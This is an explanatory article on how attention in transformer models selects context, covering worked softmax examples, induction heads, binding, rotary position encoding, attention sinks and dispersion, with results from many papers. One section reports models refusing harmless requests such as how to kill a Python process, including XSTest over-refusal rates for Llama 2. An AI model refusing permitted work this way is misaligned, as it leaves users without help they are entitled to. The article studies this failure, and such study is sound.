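# How attention selects context in transformer models, and what that means for how they frame situations

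## What is attention, and what does it mean for a model to frame a situation?

Attention is the operation that sets how much each part of a transformer's input contributes to each step of its computation. A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, and in its standard design attention is the only operation that moves information from one word to another. So when a model uses the one relevant sentence from a long conversation, attention has carried that sentence's content to where the model computes its answer. It would take further evidence to show that attention accounts for the model's whole grasp of its circumstances, including what the user wants, which facts still hold, and whether the request is real or an exercise.

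### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Image models do the same with small square patches of an image. The context is everything the model can use when it produces the next token: the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own output so far.

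The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and adds information about the token's position, because attention alone doesn't account for word order. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. In its basic version, a hidden state had 512 numbers and the stack had six layers. Later models have much longer hidden states and many more layers.

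In most language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token's hidden state take in information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. Each part adds its result to the hidden state instead of overwriting it.

After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program that runs the model picks one, appends it to the context, and repeats the computation for the next token until the reply is complete. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give a high probability to the token that came next in the training text. Chat models are then trained further on conversations.

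### One attention head, worked by hand

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For every token, the head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. Q, K and V are those vectors stacked up, one row per token. QKᵀ is the table of all dot products between queries and keys. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and a large one means a good match. The raised T means that K's rows are turned into columns so that the two matrices can be multiplied. d is the number of entries in a query or key. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. Multiplying by V then uses these weights to mix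 the values.

In the phrase "kill the process", a head working at the last token, "process", can read all three tokens, including its own. Suppose the scores after division by √d are 2 for "kill", 0 for "the" and 1 for "process". These scores are invented, as are the values, which in a real model have dozens of entries and no obvious meaning.

| Token | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
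|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| process | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The powers add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). This is a blend of all three values, with the value of "kill" contributing the most.

A token's weight depends only on how its score differs from the other tokens' scores. Adding five to every score leaves the weights unchanged. Raising the score of "kill" alone from 2 to 3 increases its weight to 0.84 and reduces the weights of the other two tokens, even though nothing about those tokens has changed.

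The head would work badly without the division by √d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce more extreme scores. With d = 64, as in the original model, the scaled scores 2, 1 and 0 come from raw dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Without scaling, softmax would give "kill" 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large make the gradients nearly zero, which means that small changes to the parameters barely alter the output and the model learns slowly or not at all.

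During training, the model's input includes the tokens it is supposed to predict. A causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. A word's hidden state therefore can't depend on anything that comes after it. In "kill the process", the hidden state of "kill" can't contain information from "process" at any layer. If the object settles the verb's meaning, the model can only work that out at "process" or a later token. The hidden state of "kill" can, however, include information from earlier messages about a frozen server.

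A single head produces one weighted average per token, which can blur together information from different tokens. The original model therefore ran eight heads in each attention part, each with its own learned matrices and its own 64-number queries, keys and values. It joined their outputs end to end and passed the result through another learned matrix to produce a 512-number output. At the same position, one head can put most of its weight on the verb while another puts it on a word two paragraphs back. Some heads have recognisable functions.

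### A borrowed name

Attention is older than the transformer. Around 2014, neural translation systems compressed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and produced the translation from that, which worked poorly for long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a system that kept a vector for every source word instead. Before each output word, the system scored all of the source vectors, turned the scores into weights with a softmax and took the weighted sum. The weights could spread over several words. For example, the French for "the" in "the man" could be *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the noun. The weights for that step covered both "the" and "man", and the system correctly produced *l'homme*. On BLEU, a standard score of overlap with human translations, the version trained on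 sentences of up to 50 words reached 26.75, against 17.82 for the same kind of system without attention.

That system still processed words one after another with a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrence and built a translation model on attention, which made training much easier to run in parallel. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) still describes the scaled dot-product form they proposed as powerful and widely used.

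The 2014 work introduced the name "attention" as an analogy. After defining the weights, Bahdanau and colleagues wrote, "Intuitively, this implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder." They did not compare this mechanism with human attention, and did not need to, because their subject was translation.

In psychology, attention is a mental ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw on psychology research in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties. They define selective attention as the ability to focus on information relevant to current goals and ignore the rest. They include three abilities under it: sustaining focus over time, shutting out distracting perceptions, and shifting focus when needed. They also note a tension between concentrating on a task and staying open to unexpected changes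 around it.

Unlike that definition, the formula contains no term for a goal. A goal can influence the attention weights only if it has affected the hidden states that supply the queries and keys, and training favours whatever weights improve the model's predictions, whether or not they serve anything a person would call a goal. A head also can't completely ignore a visible token, because softmax gives each one a weight above zero, which is why "the" kept its 0.09. Burnell and colleagues tie attention to limited cognitive resources, but a standard head scores every visible token, and its only limit is that the weights must sum to one. A model has many heads in many layers, so a token that gets little weight in one head may get the most in another.

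Models may still have selective attention. If a head's queries reflect what the user asked for, and its keys reflect what each passage is about, the head could do much of what psychologists mean by the term. But this has to be tested. The taxonomy that Burnell and colleagues propose covers what a system accomplishes and deliberately leaves open how, so in principle a system could pass a test of selective attention without any attention heads, and having thousands of them wouldn't guarantee a pass. They also list attention among the areas where existing benchmarks have large gaps, so more testing was still needed as of March 2026.

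### What a frame is

Suppose a developer has been chatting with an AI assistant about a server that stopped responding, and now types "kill the process". To respond well, the model has to treat this as a request to end a running program. It also has to identify the right process, because the conversation may contain two process numbers, one of them out of date since a restart. If a pasted log includes a line that reads like an order, the model has to give the developer's instructions more weight than that line. It also has to judge whether the server is live, with customers using it, or part of a training exercise.

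A frame, as the term is used here, is a model's working interpretation of all this: what it is being asked, which facts hold, whose instructions count and what kind of situation it is in. The word is shorthand for whatever the model's behaviour turns on. It implies no single object inside the network, and no belief or understanding in the human sense. (The frame problem in philosophy, about how a reasoner can tell what is relevant without checking everything, is a separate matter despite the shared word.)

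Chat models used to get this example wrong. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) paired 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones in their wording with 200 that are dangerous, such as "kill a person" as the counterpart of "kill a Python process". The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the operator's standing instructions at the head of the context), refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 21.6% in part. Without the system prompt, it refused 14% outright and 15.6% in part. GPT-4 refused 6.4% outright and 2% in part. The paper attributes the refusals to over-sensitivity to particular words. Its system-prompt comparison also shows that a change elsewhere in the context altered how often the same model treated the same harmless questions as dangerous.

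In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked two smaller models of that generation, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, to label questions "safe" or "unsafe". They estimated how much the alarming word contributed to each label by multiplying the attention weights by a measure of how strongly the prediction responds to them. "Kill" mattered about as much when the target was a Python process as when it was a person, and they concluded that the models use the word as a shortcut. The result doesn't establish this, because their measure records the size of a word's influence but not its direction, so it cannot show whether "kill" pushed the model towards "unsafe" or away from it. A careful human reader would also need the word "kill" to understand either question.

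Two papers show more plainly how a model's response depends on the surrounding text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports eight attempts in which Olmo-3-7B-Base, an open model without chat training, was given only the question "How can I kill a Python process?" It answered every time. The paper also reports that adding a cue of a few tokens can make a model refuse a harmless request. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the context included sample exchanges before the question. Samples that explicitly stated a refusal led to refusals of harmless requests. Samples that gave only the reasons for refusing did not, and a model shown these explained how to stop the Python process.

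### Information that is there and information that counts

When a model refuses to help with a frozen program, the information that the target is a program may never have reached the part of the computation that determines the response, or it may have got there but made no difference. Information is available if someone can read it from the hidden states, and selected if it determines the answer.

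Some XSTest replies suggest that a model can pick up on context without framing the situation accordingly. When asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 declined to explain how to harm anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". The reply mentions the game, so that context was plainly available to the model. But the model may have understood the question and refused because of a very strict policy on violence, and its behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

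*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) presents a cleaner case. Its prompts set KEY1 to apple and, after some filler, KEY2 to banana. After more filler, they end with a request for KEY1. Small open models often answer with the wrong word. The paper defines available information as I(V; H) and used information as I(V; Y), where V is the correct value, H is the hidden state at the point of answering, and Y is the word the model picks from the candidates. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Since the model computes Y from H, used information can never exceed available information, and the ratio of used to available is the fraction of the available information that reaches the output.

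Nobody can calculate I(V; H) exactly for a real model, but a lower bound is enough. Researchers usually get one with a probe, a simple classifier (typically linear) trained to read some piece of information from hidden states. If the probe's predictions carry more information about the correct value than the model's own answers do, the model must not be using all the information in its hidden states. When Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong candidate, the probe of Karim and colleagues recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. These trials were synthetic puzzles, and the researchers leave open whether the same thing explains mistakes in ordinary documents.

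A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in almost anything, so a probe needs a control. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied models that give an outdated value after the context has updated it. On such errors in Qwen2.5-7B, their probe still assigned the current value a mean probability of 84.8%. When they shuffled the labels, leaving no real relationship to learn, the mean probability was at most 6.4%.

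*What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in a model's hidden states. The probe is an extra component that researchers add, and the model itself may contain nothing that reads the same information. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from the hidden states and observed how the model's behaviour changed. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

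Ablation means deleting part of a model, such as a whole attention head or a single direction in the hidden state, to see what depends on it. Here too the result means little without a comparison, because any damage can change an answer. Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. Guo and colleagues removed heads that promote outdated values in a small model, Pythia-160M, and corrected 38.4% of its outdated answers; removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7%. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies ablation to the probe itself. The paper splits the model's internal activity into many separate features, and finds some that both the probe and the model's output depend on and others that matter only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than removing an equal number of probe-only features,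 so a good part of what the probe relied on had little to do with the model's decision.

Patching replaces a component's output with that component's output from another run. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it on an image model they had trained to count objects. They took a picture with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B erased. The model correctly counted two objects in the first and one in the second. Then they copied the hidden state of object A from the first run into the second. At the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is identical in both pictures. The hidden state of A evidently contained information about the total count, and the model was using it, though probes at those layers could read the count from object tokens only poorly.

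In the final layers the reverse was true. Probes read the count from the object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect. The model takes its final answer from a special token. A probe could read the count from that token by the middle layers, but replacing it changed the answer only in the last ones. As a preliminary explanation, Huang and Chang suggest that attention still reads from the object tokens in the middle layers but has stopped passing on their content by the end, so the count remains in those tokens but no attention head copies it elsewhere. These results come from a single small model on artificial images.

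## How do attention heads find the relevant words?

The match between queries and keys determines how much weight a head gives each word, and the value pathway determines what information it copies from those words. These two steps use separate matrices, so a head could put nearly all its weight on a noun and copy only whether it is singular or plural.

The weights alone don't show what a head contributes, because its output also depends on the tokens' value vectors. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) shows that, in the simplest case, moving weight δ from one token to another changes the head's output by δ times the difference between their value vectors. If the two value vectors are identical, moving the weight doesn't change the output.

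### Heads that copy what came next

The simplest heads select tokens by position. At each token, a previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token immediately before and copies that token's identity into the current token's hidden state.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, depend on that record. They continue repeated patterns. If the context contains A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds "preceded by A" to the hidden state of B. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches the key that carries this record, so the head attends to B. The value pathway then copies B's identity to the second A, where the model predicts the next token.

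Wenhao Wu and colleagues introduced the term "retrieval head" in 2024 for heads that do this kind of copying from long documents. As the model writes out a fact from the document, these heads attend to the passage that contains it.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) searches for previous-token and induction heads in a range of newer open models. Xu scores each head by a selectivity ratio, which is the weight the head puts on a target token divided by a baseline for the other tokens. For an induction head, the target is the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. Xu assigns each head to whichever of six classes gives it the highest ratio, as long as that ratio is at least 30. A head counts as part of a circuit, a small set of heads that together perform a task, only if its ratio is at least 50 for induction or 100 for previous-token attention.

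The paper's formula sets the baseline at 1/(T − k), where T is the number of tokens in the context and k the number of targets. This is roughly the share each token would get if the head spread its weight evenly. In Xu's 256-token test sequences, the formula can't produce a ratio above 255, yet he reports 27,776 for one previous-token head and almost 100 million for another. The baseline he used must therefore be the weight that the other tokens actually received, which a very focused head can push close to zero. With 256 tokens, a head reaches a ratio of 50 by putting only 16% to 20% of its weight on the target, depending on which baseline is used.

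Few heads passed the induction test. Xu found three or four in each of three models with about a billion active parameters, and eleven in the smaller Pythia 410M. In a model with 124 million parameters, he deleted six heads, three of them induction heads, and accuracy at completing random A B … A sequences fell from 16.1% to 0.85%. Deleting random heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%. In ordinary web text, at points where the next token had already appeared, deleting the four induction heads of OLMoE, one of the larger models, reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as deleting random heads.

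The evidence that induction depends on previous-token heads is weaker. When Xu deleted those heads from the three larger models, induction accuracy fell to 0%, 0% and 0.3%, but the models had scored only between 1% and 4.8% before. His figures for deleting random heads are also identical to those in the induction experiment, where most of the heads sit in other layers, so he apparently ran no separate control.

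Xu's results also suggest that a head can have more than one function. One head in Pythia 410M attends mainly to the first token of the context, so he doesn't classify it as an induction head, but deleting that head alone cut induction accuracy in half.

He then trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories mixed with passages that contain "The secret code is" followed by a codeword, which the model must later recall. Four heads in the first layer put 14% to 27% of their weight on the codeword, which was 42 to 95 times the average for other tokens. Deleting these heads cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while deleting four other first-layer heads made no difference. Five more copies of the model, which differed only in their random starting point, learned the task with other sets of heads.

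No attention heads come before the first layer, so a first-layer head's keys can't record that the codeword came after "The secret code is". The head can identify the codeword only by its position, or because the word is one of the 512 that Xu used as codes. That is enough when the context contains only one code.

### Two codes in one context

If each word and digit is one token, the correct next token after "The code for Anna is 7. The code for Ben is 4. The code for Anna is" is 7. An induction head that matches only the last token, "is", finds two earlier copies, one followed by 7 and the other by 4, and gives both candidates the same score. Matching "The code for" as well wouldn't help, because both earlier sentences start that way.

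The key at 7 therefore has to include "Anna", the key at 4 has to include "Ben", and the query at the final "is" has to include "Anna". Previous-token heads can arrange this in two steps. In one layer, such a head copies each name to the "is" that follows it. In a later layer, another copies from "is" to the digit, and the name goes along with it. (A head that attends two tokens back could do the same in one step.)

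Suppose the match on "is" gives both digits a scaled score of 3, and the match on the name adds 2 to the score for 7. If we ignore the other tokens, the weights change from 50% each to 88% for 7 and 12% for 4, so the head copies mostly 7 and a little of the wrong digit.

Researchers use the term binding for keeping track of which value belongs to which name. A model can have Anna, Ben, 7 and 4 in its hidden states and still fail at this. Because of the causal mask, binding also depends on word order. In "7 is Anna's code", the hidden state of 7 can't include the name, which comes later, so a head has to copy the 7 forward to "Anna" or a later word, and the query has to match that word instead. If a later sentence gave Anna a new code, her name would match both codes, and the model would have to tell which one was outdated.

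Near-matches also draw attention to the wrong tokens in trained models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a model that learned to copy text, in which the head that tracked the source also gave high scores to wrong tokens nearby, even on texts no longer than those in training. The paper attributes this to repeated or similar passages, whose surroundings match the query about as well as those of the correct token.

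Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used a binding test structured like the Anna example. The prompt has two sentences of the form "[name] lives in [city]", followed by one of the names and "lives in". In OLMoE, deleting the previous-token heads did more damage than deleting any other group Xu tried, which fits the two-step account. But the finding may not carry over to other models. Across four tasks and three models, no two task-model combinations depended on the same kind of head to a similar degree.

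Xu's results on another task show how much models can differ. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", a model should answer "Mary". Deleting previous-token heads cut Pythia 1B's accuracy on such prompts from about 90% to about 8%, but deleting the same kind of head from OLMo 1B raised its accuracy by 6 points. OLMo relied on heads that attend to the repeated name and suppress it. Selectivity was also a poor guide to which heads mattered in Pythia, where deleting the five heads most selective for the correct name raised accuracy by 7 points. A high ratio identifies a head worth testing, but Xu had to delete the heads to find out whether accuracy depended on them.

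### Small words that take in context

In the Anna example, "is" carries the name, although it means little by itself. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, report that words like this generally absorb the most from their surroundings. They inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured each word's information by how far it moved the model's answers from the average. Then they placed each word in 128 sentence templates and compared its hidden states. The hidden states of words with little information of their own varied more between sentences than those of specific words such as "Newton". The detailed results come from Llama 3.2-1B, one of ten models in the study.

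The small words absorbed more information from preceding words that matched them. Cho and colleagues gave the model pairs such as "Newton, he", saved the hidden state of the second word, and patched it into prompts where that word appeared without the first. The more the model's answers changed, the more the first word must have altered the second. Male names altered "he" more than "she", and animate nouns such as "student" altered "who" more than "which". Singular and plural nouns showed a similar pattern with "is" and "are".

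Attention must be responsible for this selectivity, since only attention moves information between tokens in these models, but the patching doesn't show which heads are involved. The test also measures only the size of the change, so it can't show whether the representation of "he" now identifies Newton or contains something vaguer, such as that the text is about a man.

The value pathway also contributes. Cho and colleagues found that it responds more strongly to the hidden states of informative words, so these words pass on more of their content than you would expect from the attention weights alone.

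### How distance enters the score

A previous-token head has to favour the token just before the current one, whatever that token means. Many current models make this possible with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position.

The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If the query and the key both move 100 tokens further along, both arrows turn by the same extra amount and the score stays the same. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) gives a short proof that only the distance between the two tokens matters. For a query and key that are m tokens apart, the score is

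S(m) = Σ aₙ cos(mωₙ + φₙ)

The sum runs over the pairs. The content of the query and key determines aₙ and φₙ, while ωₙ is the fixed speed at which pair n rotates.

These speeds differ widely. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives figures for 64 pairs with a setting that Llama 3 uses. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes more than 5,200 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so a cosine of 1 at distance zero falls to 0.54 at distance one. Fast pairs can therefore distinguish neighbouring positions. The slowest pairs barely change with distance, so their contribution depends almost entirely on content.

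This formula gives a previous-token head if training makes φₙ equal to −ωₙ, because every cosine then peaks at m = 1. Heads can also favour other distances. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* shows heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that favour a fixed distance of 0, 1 or 2 tokens, and some that favour a distance of more than 500.

Such a preference can carry over to longer texts. In a small experiment in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, the accuracy of a model with rotary encoding fell from 100% to 83% as sequences grew from 12 to 48 tokens. A model that had learned absolute positions scored 100% within its training lengths but only about 7% beyond them, where chance was 5%.

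Chen, Lv and colleagues, in *HoPE* (2025), found that learned attention declines with distance only locally and follows a U shape over the whole context. But distance does weaken content matching. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) showed that the preference for a similar token over a random one shrinks as the tokens get farther away, and concluded that longer contexts need a larger base, the setting that slows the rotations.

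Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that changing the base can't solve the problem. They prove that if one key outscores another at one distance, the probability that it scores lower than the other at a different distance approaches one half as the context grows. The preference for near tokens over far ones becomes just as unreliable. A larger base makes it easier to tell tokens apart but harder to tell positions apart. In the Anna example, a head might give 7 a higher score than 4 when the question follows immediately, but a lower one when thousands of tokens come in between, even with the same query and keys.

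A full model has many heads and layers, which might compensate for one another, but Du and colleagues report experiments in which they didn't compensate enough. Wu and colleagues, who include Du, make weaker assumptions about the queries and keys and still find a conflict within a single head. Under certain conditions, once the context exceeds some length, the head can't both keep a stable preference between two keys and distinguish adjacent positions.

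The researchers are more hopeful about partial repairs. Rescaling the fast pairs in selected heads, or freezing their rotation, improved accuracy in almost two-thirds of 49 task settings. The largest gains were 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These numbers are probably too high, because for each task the researchers reported the best of several adjustments, and they chose it using the same examples they scored it on. If some of the gain is real, though, part of these models' failure comes from how they use the encoding, and retraining or adjustment could reduce it.

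### What relevance means to a head

A head learns which words are relevant without labels, by coming to favour the matches in content and distance that helped predict the next token in the training text. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) shows that the rotation speeds a model uses depend on how far apart related tokens were in its training data.

Chedid describes attention as Bayesian estimation. Suppose one visible token is the source of the information needed, but it isn't known which. Each token has a prior probability of being the source, and this prior is suitably higher for tokens with longer key vectors. The query is a noisy copy of the source's key, with Gaussian noise of variance √d in each entry. Under these assumptions, Bayes' rule gives exactly the softmax weights. If each value vector is also the average of what its token would supply, the head's output is the estimate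 of the needed information with the lowest expected squared error.

On the Bayesian account, a head that matches only on "is" correctly gives 7 and 4 equal weight, given the evidence in its query and keys, which contain nothing about names. But Chedid chooses the prior that makes this Bayesian result hold, so it holds for any finite set of keys, even in a head with random, untrained matrices. The account therefore can't explain why trained heads favour useful words, and that explanation still has to come from what training rewarded.

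A good estimate doesn't guarantee a good prediction either, as Chedid stresses. A transformer averages the value vectors and then computes its prediction from the average, which can give a different result from computing a prediction for each source and averaging those. For example, if the values −1 and 1 are equally likely and the next step squares its input, averaging first gives 0, while squaring first gives 1. Similarly, an equal blend of the value vectors for 7 and 4 doesn't necessarily give each digit a 50% chance of being the next token.

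Training that lowers a model's overall prediction error can also make it worse at finding a particular fact. After 800 training steps, Xu's codeword model gave the right codeword 98% of the time in passages like those it had trained on, and 94% of the time when the gap was longer and the passage contained distractors. By step 4,000, its prediction error on ordinary text had fallen from 3.47 to 1.71, but its accuracy had dropped to 84% on the first test and 22% on the second.

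## What happens when nothing in the context is relevant, or when there is too much of it?

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a head that copies codewords still has to attend to something when the context contains no codeword. If it spread its weight evenly, it would add an average of the whole context to the token's hidden state. Trained models often avoid this by putting most of the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing, usually the first one.

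### The first token as a default

Researchers had noticed this pattern by 2019 and called it "null attention" or a "no-op" (no operation). Xiao and colleagues named it the attention sink in 2023, while trying to run models on endless streams of text. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. The models' predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them restored performance (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Those tokens carry little meaning, and the first is often just a marker for the start of the text.

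Sinks are very common in large models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that on average put at least 80% of their weight on the first token. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, these made up 46% of heads in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

In an invented example, a head reads 100 tokens. The first has a scaled score of 7 and the rest have 0, so the first gets 92% of the weight. If one of the other tokens matches and scores 10 instead, it gets 95% and the first token drops to 5%. A match therefore has to score higher than the first token, the sink, to get most of the weight.

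An attention weight of 92% has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. So when the head attends to the first token, the head's output vector is short and barely changes the hidden state.

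### Why models develop sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every active head blends information from several tokens, and over many layers this can make hidden states so similar that the model loses the differences between tokens. A head that attends to a sink does almost none of this blending. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the same problem in graph neural networks to stirring paints together until they become a single colour.

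To test this, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B's hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. But some of the spread could come from other harm that removing the marker does to the model. In small models they had trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

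Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into contexts of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token contexts had essentially no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts had many, though their prediction errors were similar. This fits the over-mixing account, because a longer context gives each head more to mix.

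The Llama comparison fits it too, though larger models also have more heads, and perhaps more of them are not needed for a given text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that sinks grew with model size in only one of five families. However, they counted a head as having a sink if it put more than 30% of its attention on the first token on average. By that standard, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B already had one, so a larger model could hardly have scored higher.

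Gu and colleagues argue that the first token attracts the weight because its key acts as a bias, which raises the score whatever the query is about. In Llama 3 8B the first token's key is short, but it points in a similar direction to most queries, so the dot product is large. The token's meaning matters little, since 91% of this model's heads had a sink even when the input was a random string of tokens.

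They then trained models of about 60 million parameters, in which 18% of heads normally developed a sink on the first token. When they gave each head an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, the first-token sinks disappeared, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key, and the prediction error barely changed. When they replaced the zero value with a long enough vector, the sinks moved back to the first token. The heads evidently needed a target that adds nothing to their output, and used the first token when they had no better one.

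Heads need such a target largely because their attention weights must sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2.5%, while the prediction error rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, forcing the sigmoid weights to sum to one brought the sinks back.

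The two accounts are compatible, and Xiangming Gu is an author of both papers. Both treat a sink as a way for a head to do almost nothing. Gu and colleagues explain why the head still needs a token to attend to, and Barbero and colleagues explain why doing almost nothing is useful. The papers differ on how much models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues suggest that sinks may be necessary for training capable models on long contexts, but the sigmoid models worked without them, at least at that scale. This may be because a head whose weights can all be near zero can avoid mixing information between tokens without a sink.

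The training objective also affects how much attention the first token receives. Rizwan and colleagues trained models of about a million parameters to retrieve a value from a synthetic sequence. When the training scored only the answer, the first token received 4.9% of the attention. When the models also had to predict every other token, it received 31.6% on average, although the three runs ranged from 9% to 46%. Predicting every token requires an output at many points where a head has no useful token to attend to. Gu and colleagues removed most sinks by changing only the architecture, so Rizwan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the sink comes from the objective rather than the architecture.

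### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular parts of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. At the first position, the first layer's feed-forward network turns this vector into very large values in three entries of the hidden state. In later layers, the key matrices turn these entries into a key that matches the query bias, a fixed vector that the head adds to every query. So every later token gives the first position a high attention score, whatever either token means.

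They tested this on 300 short texts by changing one part of the model at a time and measuring the attention weight on the first token from tokens in the second half of each text.

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Erase the first token's identity but keep its position | 56.1% |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 1.7% |
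| Remove the query bias | 25.1% |
| Cut the three large entries out of the keys | 36.7% |
| Cut three random entries out of the keys | 56.3% |

The position vector is clearly crucial to the sink. The query bias and the three entries account for only part of it, since much of the sink remains without them. The result supports Gu and colleagues' view that the first token gets a bonus unrelated to its meaning. It doesn't test the over-mixing account, and Ran-Milo and colleagues say they explain how the sink arises, not why it is useful.

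The sink circuit in GPT-2 can't be universal, because sinks also form in models with no query bias, no position vectors or no feed-forward networks. A repair aimed at one of these components might therefore work in GPT-2 and fail elsewhere, and a model trained without that component might form a sink another way.

### Too many competing tokens

Suppose the earlier example grows to 100,000 tokens and the scores stay the same. If the context contains no match, the sink gets 1.1% of the weight instead of 92%, so the head can no longer do nothing and averages over almost the whole context. If there is a match, it gets 18% of the weight instead of 95%. This spreading of weight across more tokens is called dispersion, and it weakens both the sink and the head's ability to pick out relevant tokens.

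Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that dispersion is unavoidable in ordinary transformers if the context becomes long enough. Let *M* be the highest score a head can give and *m* the lowest. Before normalisation, a token's share is at most *e* to the power *M*. The total over *n* tokens is at least *n* times *e* to the power *m*. Dividing one by the other gives

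weight ≤ e^(M − m) / n

If the spread *M* − *m* can't grow with the context, every weight shrinks towards zero as *n* increases. The spread is bounded because the vocabulary is finite. The first layer can receive only a fixed set of token vectors, and each later layer turns bounded inputs into bounded outputs. Attention keeps its outputs bounded because a weighted average stays within the range of the values it averages.

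The calculation is simplest when one relevant token outscores every rival by the same gap *g*. Its weight is then

w = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With a gap of 5, this gives about 0.60 among 100 tokens, 0.13 among 1,000 and 0.0015 among 100,000. Solving the formula for the gap gives

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

For a fixed weight *w*, the second term is constant, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Each tenfold increase in rivals adds about 2.3 to the required gap.

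| Tokens in the context | Weight with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for half the weight | Gap needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 | 16.0 |

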